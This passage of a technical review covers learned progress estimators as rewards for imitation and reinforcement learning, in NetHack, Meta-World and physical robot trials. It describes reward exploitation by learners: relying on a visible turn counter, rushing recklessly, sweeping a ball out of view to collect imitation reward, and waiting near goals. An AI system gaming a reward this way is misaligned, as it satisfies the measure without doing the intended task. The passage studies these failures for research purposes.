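The underlying algorithm was Muesli, a reinforcement learning method derived from the game-playing program MuZero. The group compared ELE with Muesli alone and with four additions to it, all of which also received the task reward:

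- FORM learns to predict the experts' next screen and rewards transitions that are more typical of the experts than of the learner.
- BCO works out which action probably connects two successive screens, labels the recordings with these guesses and then clones them.
- GAIfO is adversarial imitation with a classifier that compares pairs of successive screens.
- RND uses no demonstrations and rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar screens.

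Each method trained for a billion steps, five times per task. For the Oracle task, that is roughly 1.8 million games at ELE's average length.

ELE did about as well as the competing methods on Score and Scout, where rewards are frequent. It also succeeded on all five tasks that give a single reward at the end, while the competing methods earned nothing on four of them. On the fifth, Depth 2, which is the shortest task, FORM also did well. In a statistical comparison across all the tasks, ELE outperformed FORM with about 70 per cent confidence and each of the other methods with at least 85 per cent.

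FORM has to predict the next screen, which helps explain the difference. Nobody can know what lies behind a closed door, and ten experts with different styles may act differently in the same situation. ELE only has to judge which of two screens comes later, and by how much.

### The turn counter

NetHack can show the current turn number on the screen. An estimator trained with this counter visible relied almost entirely on it. Its prediction error was far lower than that of an estimator trained without the counter, but it was much worse at guiding learners. On Depth 4 and Oracle, learners trained with it explored poorly because the turn number usually rises whatever the player does, so even random key presses earned a bonus.

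Bruce and colleagues therefore hid the counter from every method, which was easy because it always appears in the same place. They warn that other environments may reveal the time in subtler ways, although a visible timer might help in tasks without steady progress, such as balancing a pole.

Without the counter, the estimator responded to more meaningful changes. In a typical game, its largest estimates of progress came when the learner revealed part of the map, gained an experience level or went down to a new dungeon level. It was also sensitive to gold, armour, magic power, the character's abilities and the game score. The score helps to predict time because it rises during expert games, although the group had rejected it as a measure of progress. Hiding the counter therefore still left at least one cue that a learner could increase without getting closer to winning.

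### Faster and more reckless than the experts

Over the first 500 steps of a game, the trained learners accumulated estimated progress faster than both the experts and the intermediate human player. Bruce and colleagues describe the learners' play as "relatively reckless", whereas people played much more carefully.

Both the labels and the task help explain this. An expert who rests to heal, or waits in a corridor for a monster, can prevent a later death. Little changes on the screen during that time, so the estimator is unlikely to count it as progress. A learner that runs to the next staircase can gain more estimated progress in the same eight steps, and the estimate does not account for the added risk.

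In these tasks, the risk was often worth taking. An episode ended as soon as the learner reached the milestone, so it did not matter if the character was by then badly hurt or out of food. The discount factor of 0.997 also gave later consequences little weight. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5 per cent of its value, and a full game can last 30,000 steps. Discounting made the task reward favour speed too, so the recklessness may not come from the progress bonus alone.

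The experiments show that a learner can score higher than the experts on the progress estimate without playing as well as they do. All seven tasks end early in the game, so they do not measure how much rushing would hurt a player who has to survive to the end.

### Adding a better view of the screen

With only 200 million training steps, ELE did worse than plain Muesli on the Score and Scout tasks. Mazoure and colleagues examined this weakness and suspected that reducing an expert's game to a single number discards much of the information in the recording.

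Their remedy uses the same recordings a second time, to train an encoder, the part of the network that turns a screen into a list of numbers. The encoder learns by contrast. Starting from a screen s, it has to pick out a screen s⁺ that came soon afterwards in the same game from a set that also contains randomly drawn screens:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{h(s,s^+)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{h(s,s')}}.$$

Here h scores how well two screens fit together, and the sum runs over s⁺ and the random screens. The gap between s and s⁺ is usually short, averaging about 20 steps. To tell s⁺ from the random screens well, the encoder has to represent whatever helps predict how a game will continue, including details that are of little use for estimating elapsed time.

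Over five training runs per task, the encoder greatly improved results on Score and Scout, with or without the progress bonus. ELE also learned faster with the encoder on every task with a single final reward, including Oracle, which was given 500 million steps. Without the bonus, however, the encoder did poorly on the harder of these tasks. Mazoure and colleagues conclude that the progress bonus helps a learner find a reward and the encoder then helps it learn from that reward.

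One variant of ELE reused the progress estimator's layers as the encoder to save a step. It improved faster than ordinary ELE at first but ended up worse, apparently because features that are enough to estimate progress are too narrow for choosing actions.

### NetHack after Explore Like Experts

A language model has since won NetHack by a different method. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. The model played through a terminal, using supporting software it had written itself. In November, the company Antithesis also reported wins, in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026).

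Progress derived from human games is now used mainly to score other agents. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, uses the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that an agent reached. It converts each into the share of human players who went on to win from there, and takes the higher of the two. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the starting point counts as 0 per cent and winning as 100. Unlike ELE's estimate, this measure accounts for human players who failed. But it still gives full credit for depth to a character who rushes to a deep level and dies there.

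*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* rejects BALROG's measure as a training reward because it changes too rarely, and recommends rewarding newly revealed map squares instead. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, likewise use BALROG's measure only for evaluation. They trained language models on the change in game score and gave them small programs for tasks such as exploring and fighting. Their best model averaged 5.25 per cent progress on that measure. *Motif* (2023) instead asks a language model which of two game messages suggests more progress.

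In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) also chose their rewards by hand. The main reward is for revealing the map, and a second policy decides from moment to moment how much weight to give better armour, experience, food and going back upstairs. Bruce and colleagues' estimator had picked up map squares, experience and armour from the recordings without anyone listing them. Matthews and colleagues trained for 40 billion steps, 40 times as many as Bruce and colleagues, so comparing their results does not show which source of reward is better.

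An estimator trained on time order to compare two screens would probably treat a useful return upstairs as a setback, because deeper levels usually come later in expert recordings. Players may need to go back up to find the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on one of levels 2 to 4. A standard learner rewarded only for revealing the map entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games, probably because it kept descending and never went back for an entrance it had missed. Adding a reward for going up made visits much more frequent. The estimator's error would be a greater problem after the player finds the Amulet, when the rest of the game leads upwards. To recognise that climb as progress, the estimator would need some sign on the screen, or a memory, that the player already has the Amulet.

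## The order in which skills are learned

Most tasks combine several skills, such as grasping a ball, carrying it and letting go, and the reward affects which one a learner acquires first. A success-only reward gives the learner nothing until it completes the whole task in one attempt. A reward that increases with progress also reinforces the first step, which an untrained policy can sometimes complete by chance. Once the learner repeats that step reliably, it gets more chances to try the next one. The shape of the reward therefore produces an easy-to-hard sequence, which researchers call a curriculum, without anyone planning it.

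*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) studies exploration with a toy problem, the blind cliff walk, which shows how much a curriculum can reduce the practice a learner needs. The learner must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, and a wrong choice sends it off the cliff and back to the start. If only the last step earns a reward, a learner that chooses at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to get it, or about a million when N = 20. If every correct step instead earns a small reward and there is no penalty for falling, the learner can master the first choice, then the second and so on, which takes on the order of N² steps, or about 400.

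This saving depends on whether the learner keeps the reward for progress it later loses. If the reward is the change in estimated progress and a fall resets the estimate to zero, the loss cancels all the earlier gains, apart from the effect of discounting. In the ball-and-basket example, grasping the ball raises the estimate by 0.15. If the arm drops the ball ten steps later, the estimate falls by 0.15, but the discounted total is still 0.014 with γ = 0.99 and 0.12 with γ = 0.85. The reward therefore encourages grasping much more strongly when the learner discounts future rewards more heavily.

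These figures are calculated from the formulas, and for trained progress estimators the curriculum effect is mostly inferred. Lee and colleagues recorded how often their goal-proximity learners succeeded, but not which skill appeared first. *TimeRewarder*'s learner acquired parts of tasks without a success bonus. This is consistent with a curriculum effect, but the result does not show how the order of learning differs between rewards. The most direct measurements of the effect come from other kinds of reward.

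### Task progress and training progress

Task progress is how far along the task a state is, while training progress is how much of the demonstration the learner has mastered. A ball held over the basket has high task progress even if a beginner got it there by luck. A progress estimator measures only task progress, so a program that deliberately arranges a curriculum needs another way to measure training progress.

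One option is to choose which skill to practise next by tracking changes in the success rate. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, trained a learner to obtain any of 107 items on request in the game Minecraft, where making one item often requires having others first. Their program mostly chose items whose success rate had recently changed. It tracked changes because chance can keep the success rate itself low. If only a fifth of games start in a jungle, for example, a learner that has mastered collecting jungle wood may still succeed only 20 per cent of the time.

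The learner learned to obtain 82 items in more than 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 for a learner that practised all items equally often. The curriculum does not account for all of the difference, because the better learner also received a bonus for obtaining new items. When the program tracked only improvements, the learner forgot and relearned many items in cycles. Tracking losses as well prevented this. Each item was a stated goal and there were no demonstrations, so the experiment concerns measuring training progress, not imitation.

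### Sweeping the ball away

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found that rewards for imitating the later steps of a demonstration can keep a learner from acquiring an earlier skill. They trained a simulated arm on Meta-World's basketball task from videos, without a task reward. When the arm had to imitate only the early part of the demonstration, it quickly learned to grasp the ball, so grasping was not too difficult in itself. When it had to imitate the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved an empty gripper to the basket.

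Liu and colleagues attribute this to progress dependency, which means that a task's later steps count only if the learner has done the earlier ones. Moving the gripper to the basket is useless without the ball, but the learner still earned a reward for it.

The reward came from optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, and not from a progress estimator trained on time order. Let o₁, …, o_T be the frames of the learner's attempt and oᵉ₁, …, oᵉ_T those of a demonstration. The cost c of matching two frames is the difference between their image features, which come from a network trained on ordinary photographs. A transport plan μ divides each frame's weight of 1/T among the frames of the other video, and μ* is the plan with the lowest total cost. The reward for frame i is

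$$r_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} c(o_i, o^e_j)\,\mu^*(i,j).$$

An empty gripper travelling to the basket looks much like one carrying a ball, so the sweeping policy scored well for most of the attempt. During practice the arm sometimes lifted the ball, but then usually dropped it or failed to take it to the basket. These attempts scored higher than sweeping in the first steps and much lower afterwards, so the learning algorithm gave lifting a low value and rarely selected it again.

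An invented example shows how the discount factor affects this choice. Suppose lifting earns 0.1 more per step than sweeping for 10 steps, then 0.1 less per step for the next 90. With γ = 0.99, the early advantage is worth 0.96 and the later disadvantage 5.4, so sweeping is better. With γ = 0.85, the advantage is worth 0.54 and the disadvantage 0.13, so lifting is better.

A hand-written reward avoids the problem by giving credit only while the gripper holds the ball. A trained progress estimator would also avoid it if it tracked the ball's position, but would score the empty gripper highly if it tracked the gripper's position instead. Liu and colleagues group goal proximity with the rewards they criticise, but none of their experiments uses a trained progress estimator.

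### Raising the discount factor as the learner improves

Liu and colleagues' remedy, automatic discount scheduling, leaves the reward unchanged and makes the learner short-sighted at first. The program keeps a number k, the number of demonstration steps that the learner has mastered so far, and repeats these steps:

1. The learner makes an attempt, receives the optimal-transport rewards and updates its policy.
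2. For each of the attempt's first k + 1 frames, the program finds the most similar frame among the first k + 1 frames of a demonstration and writes down its position. An attempt might give the sequence 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7.
3. The program finds the longest strictly increasing subsequence, which may skip entries. Here it has five entries, either 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 1, 2, 4, 6, 7. A perfect copy of the demonstration would give seven.
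4. The program applies the same measure to every pair of demonstrations. If the attempt's best result is at least 0.9 times the lowest result for any pair, k goes up by one. If the two least similar demonstrations scored 5, the attempt would need 4.5 and would pass. If they scored 6, it would need 5.4 and would fail.
5. The program sets the discount factor to

$$\gamma = 0.2^{1/k}.$$

The formula gives a discount factor of about 0.85 at k = 10, 0.97 at k = 50 and 0.98 at k = 100. Every reward after step k then counts for at most 20 per cent of its value. Without a time limit on the attempt, the first k steps would have 80 per cent of the total weight.

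The group tested the method on nine Meta-World tasks, with ten video demonstrations per task and eight training runs of 2 million frames. The method had the highest final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster than the competing methods on all except door locking, where every method had a low success rate. Adding the schedule to the adversarial reward improved results on five of the nine tasks.

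Automatic scheduling also beat fixed discount factors of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, and it generally beat two preset schedules that raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 over half a million or a million frames. The automatic schedule slowed down where a task was hard. γ stayed level while the learner worked out how to grasp and lift the ball in basketball, and how to fit a ring onto a peg in an assembly task.

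These plateaus are the most direct evidence that the learner acquired skills in the demonstrated order, although they depend on the program's own test of mastery. In the experiments, the best amount of short-sightedness also depended on where in the task the difficulty lay. A value below 0.2 helped in basketball, where the critical step comes early, and a value above 0.2 helped in assembly, where it comes late.

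Liu and colleagues tried simpler ways to use the same information. Hiding the later part of the demonstration until the learner was ready improved on plain optimal transport but did worse than changing γ. If the program underestimated the learner's progress, the learner received no feedback on later steps and got stuck, whereas a low γ only reduces that feedback. Using the increasing subsequence itself as the reward worked poorly, probably because it cannot distinguish a rough copy from a precise one once the frames are in order.

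The design of the mastery test has two weaknesses. An arm that made the right movements at half speed would match each demonstration frame about twice, so its increasing subsequence would be about half as long and it would fail the test. Because k never falls, a learner that forgot how to grasp would keep its high discount factor. The Minecraft experiment suggests that forgotten skills are worth tracking.

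### How well the result held up

In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison under harder conditions, moving the goal in every attempt and supplying only two demonstrations. They ran each method five times on nine Meta-World tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Reward | Discount factor | Basketball | Average of nine tasks |
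|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | Not stated | 0 | 20.8 |
| Optimal transport | Fixed at 0.99 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Optimal transport | Fixed at 0.9 | 76.6 | 35.5 |
| Optimal transport | Automatic schedule | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| TemporalOT, Fu and colleagues' method | Not stated | 94.4 | 61.1 |

The results strongly support the idea that distant rewards interfere with learning to grasp, since lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised success in basketball from 0 to 77 per cent. They give less support to the automatic schedule, which was no better on average than a fixed γ of 0.9. The schedule's success rate in basketball had a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points, so some runs must have gone far better than others. One possible reason is that with only two demonstrations, the mastery test has a single pair to compare.

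TemporalOT changes the reward instead of the discount factor. Fu and colleagues point out that ordinary optimal transport ignores order. For example, an attempt that waits at the start and then moves to the next position gets the same total reward as one that moves there and comes back. TemporalOT compares short runs of frames and matches frames only if they come from about the same point in each video. This assumes that the learner and the demonstrator move at similar speeds. When Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball demonstration fourfold, success fell from 94 to 44 per cent.

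Neither the schedule nor TemporalOT can help if the image features don't capture the object. In one task, learners had to put a brown block into a hole, but the block was nearly the same colour as the table. They copied the arm's path and left the block behind. The schedule's mastery test uses the same features, so this behaviour could pass the test and cause the schedule to raise γ too soon.

### Requiring the steps in order

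Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, put the order of steps into the reward without assuming equal speeds. Their method, ORCA, compares the learner's frame at time t with demonstration frame j and gives the match a score m(t, j) between 0 and 1. It then computes q(t, j), which measures how fully the learner has covered the first j frames in order by time t:

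$$q(t,j) = \max\bigl[\,q(t-1,\,j),\;\; m(t,j)\cdot q(t,\,j-1)\,\bigr].$$

The first term preserves coverage already achieved. The second multiplies the score for the current frame by the coverage of all the frames before it, so skipping a step reduces the credit for every later step. The reward at time t is the coverage of all frames but the last, multiplied by the current match with the last frame.

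When the task was to grasp a stick and push a bottle with it, a learner trained only with ORCA still skipped the stick and pushed the bottle directly. Suppose the arm scores 0.6 for the grasp merely because it passes near the stick, and 1 for everything else. It then receives 60 per cent of the full reward at the end without holding the stick. A reward enforces progress dependency only if a near miss on an essential step scores close to zero.

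Huey and colleagues dealt with this by training the learner with TemporalOT for the first half of practice, so that it learned to spend time on every step, and then with ORCA, so that it learned to work faster. With demonstrations at normal speed, this raised the average return on Meta-World tasks from 0.33 to 0.57 of the expert's.

With demonstrations that sped up partway through, ORCA reached 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT. The initial training made almost no difference on average. Basketball remained unsolved in this test: ORCA reached 0.01 of the expert's return with the initial training and 0.07 without it.

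### Starting near the goal

Another approach is to teach the last step first. If an attempt begins with the ball already in the gripper above the basket, the learner only has to let go. A program can then move the starting point back to lifting, then to grasping. This avoids the empty-gripper problem because every attempt starts with the earlier steps already done.

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot from starting states progressively further from the goal, without using demonstrations. They first placed the robot in a state where the task was finished and had it take up to 50 random actions, which produced new starting states nearby. After some training, they kept the starting states from which the robot succeeded between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and took random actions from those to produce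 more. They also mixed in earlier starting states so that the robot would not forget how to succeed from them.

The only reward was for reaching the goal. Ordinary training from the full range of starts succeeded about 10 per cent of the time at putting a ring on a peg and 2 per cent at turning a key in a lock, mostly from starts where the task was nearly done. Policies trained backwards from the goal succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference to performance on the ring task and considerably worsened it on the key task.

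The method needs a known goal state, a way to put the robot in any state and a task that random actions can undo. It might fail with a ball in a deep basket, since random movements would rarely grasp the ball and lift it out. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) raises this objection and takes its starting states from a demonstration instead. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that the starts produced in one round can be unrepresentative, which may make the policy too specialised or slow the spread to new starts. Selecting starts by success rate is also open to Kanitscheider and colleagues' objection that a start where luck limits success to 20 per cent would never leave the selected range.

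Salimans and Chen trained a policy to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Each attempt started from a point in a single recorded demonstration, and they moved that point earlier whenever at least 20 per cent of attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game. The final policy scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration, partly by using a reappearing key that the demonstrators didn't know about. In the blind cliff walk, the method needed on the order of N² steps instead of 2^N.

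The game score supplied the reward, so the demonstration determined where practice began but not what counted as success. The method required saved game states, careful tuning and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which limited the experiment to one full run. It did not work on two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. When the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the score fell to about 10,000, which suggests that the policy performed poorly after small departures from its usual route.

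Using several demonstrations can help with new starts and goals. In *Automatic Curricula via Expert Demonstrations*, Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2021) divided demonstrations into sections and moved practice to an earlier section once the average return passed a threshold. After the earliest section, practice continued from random new starts. Combined with cloning, the method learned to pick up and place a block from one demonstration and to stack two blocks from 20. The reward was 1 when the blocks were in place and 0 otherwise.

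Dai and colleagues assume that demonstrations contain no unnecessary detours, and their scripted arm moved in straight lines. If a person dropped the ball while recording a demonstration, the starting points would no longer go from easy to hard. Working backwards, the learner would have to start with the ball on the table before it tried the easier start, earlier in the recording, with the ball in the gripper. On a physical robot, someone would also have to recreate each intermediate state, including those in mid-air. A progress reward doesn't require these resets or a separate success test, but the learner has to find the early steps by itself.

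### Splitting the task into stages

A person can also mark the order of skills in the recordings. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, did this for folding T-shirts, because the time needed to flatten a shirt varied so much that elapsed time gave the same flattened shirt labels from 0.2 to 0.8. Annotators marked where each stage began and ended. The label for a frame in stage k is

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t,$$

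where ᾱ_k is the average share of a recording that stage k takes up, P_{k−1} is the sum of the shares of the earlier stages, and τ_t runs from 0 to 1 within the stage. Grabbing the shirt, moving it and flattening it took 5, 5 and 25 per cent of the time on average, so a flattened shirt always has the label 0.35. Folding took 55 per cent, so the label halfway through folding is 0.625.

In SARM, one network identifies the stage of the task, and a second estimates progress within that stage. This can make credit for later steps depend on completing earlier ones. In one attempt, the robot nearly finished folding a shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND's estimator scored this highly, whereas SARM's estimate reflected the failure. However, SARM's first network must identify the stage correctly. If it mistook an empty gripper over a basket for the start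 of the release stage, the estimate would include full credit for grasping and carrying.

SARM's main results provide little evidence about the order of learning, because Chen and colleagues used its progress estimates to weight demonstrations for cloning. They gave full weight to actions that quickly raised the estimate and none to actions that lowered it. Cloning trains on all stages at once, so the weights affect which examples the learner copies but not which stage it learns first. Starting with a flattened shirt, the robot succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts with SARM's estimates, 6 with ReWiND's and 1 with unweighted cloning. Starting with a crumpled shirt, it succeeded in 8, 3 and 0 attempts, respectively.

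The group used the estimate as a reward in one simulated task, picking up a cube, and reported that it improved the policy. But that policy had already reached a high success rate by cloning 300 demonstrations, so the test does not show whether stages help a policy that has just started learning.

Stages also require someone to define the steps, which comes closer to stating the goal. Chen and colleagues discarded recordings that lacked the full sequence, so an estimator trained this way may undervalue a valid shortcut or a different order. *SARM2* (2026) reduces the annotation needed for each new task by sharing one stage estimator across many tasks and having it sort movements into 22 general types. Other estimators have a language model write the list of steps. Liang and colleagues warn that if the list is wrong, the score can still rise smoothly as the robot carries out the wrong procedure.

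## Evidence from physical robots

Most of the estimators described so far learned one task, or a few related ones, from recordings of those tasks. Newer ones start from a large vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of many tasks. Such a model already has some ability to recognise objects such as drawers and bananas and to interpret instructions, so it may be able to estimate progress on a task that nobody has demonstrated. This matters most on physical robots, because every demonstration and every hour of practice takes somebody's time.

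### What pretraining and more tasks added

Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by changing only the network that supplied the reward. The learner always started from the same kind of policy and had to push blocks around a simulated table. The best rewards came from PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter network pretrained on images and text together. A network whose image and text parts were pretrained separately did worse, even when it trained on 80 per cent of the demonstrations and PaLI on only 20 per cent. A reward network that started with random weights hardly improved the policy when demonstrations were few.

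The variety of tasks seems to matter more than the number of recordings. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained estimators on different fractions of a large collection and tested them on new tasks. The error fell across the whole range as tasks were added, but soon stopped falling when every task was already included and only recordings were added. Similarly, *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that when an estimator had trained on more types of task, a robot learning from its rewards could master more new tasks.

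### A goal in words, pictures or a demonstration

An estimator for one task can treat the ending its recordings share as the goal. The recordings for a general estimator end in thousands of different ways, so someone has to specify the goal of each new task.

The three systems from Ghasemipour, Huang and Schroeder and their respective colleagues take a sentence as input, such as an instruction to open the drawer. Robo-Dopamine, from Tan and colleagues, takes a sentence and images of the starting state and the finished task. For a new task, it also needs one demonstration to fine-tune the estimator. In all four systems, a person states the goal and the estimator replaces the numerical reward. The trials therefore do not test whether a robot can infer an unstated goal from demonstrations.

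An instruction can also be less precise than the test researchers use to judge success. In one of Schroeder and colleagues' tasks, the instruction was to push a can "near" a cube, but an attempt counted as successful only if the can ended within 1 centimetre of the cube.

### Rewarding, filtering and stopping

Training can use a progress estimate as a reward for each step of practice, as a filter that selects which recorded actions the policy should copy, or as a stop signal that ends an attempt and marks it as a success. The same error in the estimate harms training differently in each of these uses.

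Suppose an estimator gives too high a score to a ball pressed against the outside of the basket. If the score is used as a reward, the learner can find that state and return to it, so a rare error may become common. If the score is used to filter recordings, some bad ones get into the training data, but the learner can't seek out more. If the score is used as a stop signal, the attempt ends before the ball goes in, and the program may record a failure as a success. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) identifies a reliable check of success and failure as a condition for robots to improve by retraining on their own attempts.

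### Steps to go as both reward and stop signal

Ghasemipour and colleagues' network receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs a probability for each possible number of steps remaining. Its average prediction, d, supplies the reward:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

where o is the observation and g the goal. A robot that advances at the demonstrators' usual pace earns about 1 per step. The attempt ends when d falls below a very small number of steps, when time runs out or when an operator intervenes.

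The group made two copies of the trained network. One stayed fixed and supplied the reward and the stop signal, while the other controlled the robot and was trained further with REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of each action in proportion to the discounted rewards that followed it. The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward 22 steps away counted for about a tenth of its value.

The probabilities contain more information than the average. When a simulated robot let go of a peg too early, the prediction spread from one narrow peak to several, corresponding to quick and slow recoveries. The reward depends only on the average, so it is the same for an even chance of finishing in 5 or 45 steps as for a certain finish in 25. Ghasemipour and colleagues leave rewards that account for risk to future work.

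In the main physical test, each robot arm pushed one coloured block to another on a table. Three or four robots practised at the same time for about 20 hours per experiment. One operator watched them all, put back blocks that fell off and reset any table whose blocks had not been shuffled for five minutes. Practice raised the success rate from about 62 per cent to about 87 per cent, and the number of attempts was about 3 per cent of the number of demonstrations of the task in the full dataset. Before practice, policies cloned from 20 per cent and 80 per cent of the demonstrations had almost the same success rate, so adding demonstrations had largely stopped helping.

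The group then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana. The demonstrations contained no bananas, and a banana tends to spin when the arm pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the policy's success rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent, and it learned to push the banana at its middle or tips. This is good evidence that the estimator could reward a movement that was not in its recordings, although the policy had already improved through practice with blocks.

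Success could fall if training continued past its best point, so the method still needs a way to decide when to stop. In simulation, the researchers stopped when measured success levelled off. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers supplemented the progress estimate with a bonus when the simulator detected success.

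### Signed changes between two moments

Robo-Dopamine compares a "before" state with an "after" state and predicts the relative advance or setback between them. Tan and colleagues trained it on about 3,400 hours of video from robots, simulators and people. Annotators marked key moments that divide each expert recording into stages, and the group sampled the same number of frames from every stage. With four stages, each counts as a quarter of the progress even if one takes much longer. This avoids some of the distortion in labels based directly on elapsed time.

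A running total of predicted changes accumulates errors, so the system averages it with two other estimates, one comparing the current state with the starting image and one comparing it with the goal image. In tests on three physical tasks, the average success rate was 85 per cent with all three estimates and between 62.5 and 70 per cent with only one.

An optional check uses disagreement as a warning. If f_start and f_goal are the estimates from the two reference images and f̄ is their average, the program multiplies each update by

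$$w = \exp\left[-\alpha\left(\frac{f_{\text{goal}}-f_{\text{start}}}{\bar f}\right)^2\right].$$

With α = 20, the value in the group's simulations, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 give a weight of about 0.91, while estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 give about 0.0001, which leaves the running estimate almost unchanged. The check cannot help if both comparisons are wrong in the same way, for example because neither camera view shows that a peg is loose.

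Tan and colleagues report that, with one demonstration for the estimator, the system raised success from near zero to 95 per cent in about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice. The policy had first trained on 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, a person corrected unsafe actions, and the corrected actions became further training examples. Without the estimator's demonstration, average success on the three tasks fell from 85 to 63 per cent.

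The other numbers in the claim are also unclear. In the results, the 150 attempts are the practice needed to reach 80 per cent of the final success rate, which would be about 76 per cent success, not 95. The starting success rate is the 9.8 per cent average over eight tasks after cloning 50 demonstrations. But in a separate test, cloning succeeded in 5 to 8 of 20 attempts on each of three of those tasks. Those three alone would bring the eight-task average to at least 12.5 per cent, so the figures must come from different evaluations.

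Tan and colleagues found that robots rewarded for the simple change in estimated progress got stuck in nearly finished states, but Ghasemipour and colleagues used that form of reward successfully. The tasks may explain part of the difference in results. A robot can easily push a block back if the block goes too far, but a failed insertion may undo much of the work, so the robot has more reason to wait.

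### Seconds to completion, with a person judging success

RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until the robot completes the instruction. Like goal proximity, this label depends only on the time remaining, so it varies with the demonstrator's speed. A moment five seconds from the end gets the same label in a ten-second task as in a ten-minute one, which makes it easier to combine recordings of different tasks.

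Huang and colleagues assembled more than 7,000 hours of recordings, divided them into about 3 million clips and trimmed the ends of some so that movements after the task was complete would not count as progress. The main model has 8 billion parameters and takes eight frames at a time. It predicts the time remaining at each frame and the signed time between neighbouring frames.

A network could reduce its training error by learning that later frames in the input usually have less time remaining. To prevent this, the group sampled frames at irregular intervals and put half of the sequences in random order. The other half moved mostly forwards, with occasional steps back. The group also stopped the network from using its prediction for one frame to extrapolate the next during training. For 10 per cent of clips, they substituted the wrong instruction and trained the model to report the mismatch.

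In the robot trials, the estimate supplied a shaping reward alongside a task reward. If v is the predicted number of seconds remaining, each step before success earns

$$r_t = -1 + \kappa\,(v_t - \gamma v_{t+1}), \qquad \kappa = 0.1.$$

The −1 becomes 0 on the step that completes the task. With γ = 0.99, for example, a step that reduces the estimate from 20 to 19 seconds receives a reward of about −0.88, while a mistake that raises it from 20 to 25 receives about −1.48. An operator marked success, ended failed attempts and reset the scene, so the estimator's output did not affect what counted as finished.

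The four tasks were to put bread in a basket, serve a steak with a spatula, put a box in a drawer and move a box with two arms. Huang and colleagues compared RynnValue with the success-only reward and with Robometer, another general reward model. They tested each policy 20 times on each task. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Reward | Practice on the robot | Training on existing recordings |
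|---|---|---|
| Success only | 48.8 | 22.5 |
| Success and Robometer | 52.5 | 63.8 |
| Success and RynnValue | 72.5 | 82.5 |

The practice result in the paper's summary, a rise from 52.5 to 72.5 per cent, compares two reward models, not the same policy before and after practice. The policies for bread and steak began practice after cloning, and those for the other two tasks began after earlier training with Robometer's rewards. The drawer task allows the cleanest before-and-after comparison because the objects always started in the same place. Its success rate went from 50 per cent before practice to 70 with RynnValue, 65 with Robometer and 40 with the success-only reward. With 20 attempts, a difference of 10 points is only two attempts.

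The gap is larger when all three rewards are applied to the same existing recordings. Exact shaping does not change which policy is best, but an algorithm may not find that policy from limited recordings. These recordings included failures as well as about 100 successes per task, and the shaping reward helped the algorithm identify useful actions in them.

### Progress as the only reward, from a random policy

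Schroeder and colleagues trained a learner that began with random actions and received no demonstrations or success labels. Its only rewards were SOLE-R1's estimates.

SOLE-R1 is an 8-billion-parameter model that receives the instruction, the first frame of the attempt, recent frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short description of what has changed, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. The reward is the scaled and clipped score rather than the change in score. This can encourage a learner to wait next to the goal if finishing ends the attempt. On the physical robot, attempts lasted 20 steps, so a learner that finished early could keep collecting the highest reward.

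For real videos, the group based the training labels on time order and reversed some stretches so that the labels fell. For simulated videos, they inserted random actions into demonstrations to create actual failures. They calculated progress in these videos from the distance between gripper and object and the distance between object and goal, with weights tuned to each task. People had therefore written progress measures for the training tasks, though not for the new tasks the robot learned later.

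After the model learned to write explanations, a further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded it for accurate scores. The score is only a few characters of the output, so training on whole explanations puts little emphasis on getting the score right. Learners did better with the model that had this extra training.

The learner attempted 40 tasks, 34 in simulation and six on a physical arm, and reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 of them. With rewards from general-purpose models, it reached that level on seven tasks using GPT-5 and five using Gemini. The physical tasks included touching a strawberry, lifting a can and opening a drawer. The robot performed about 1,500 actions an hour for two hours, or roughly 150 attempts, and a person reset the scene by hand.

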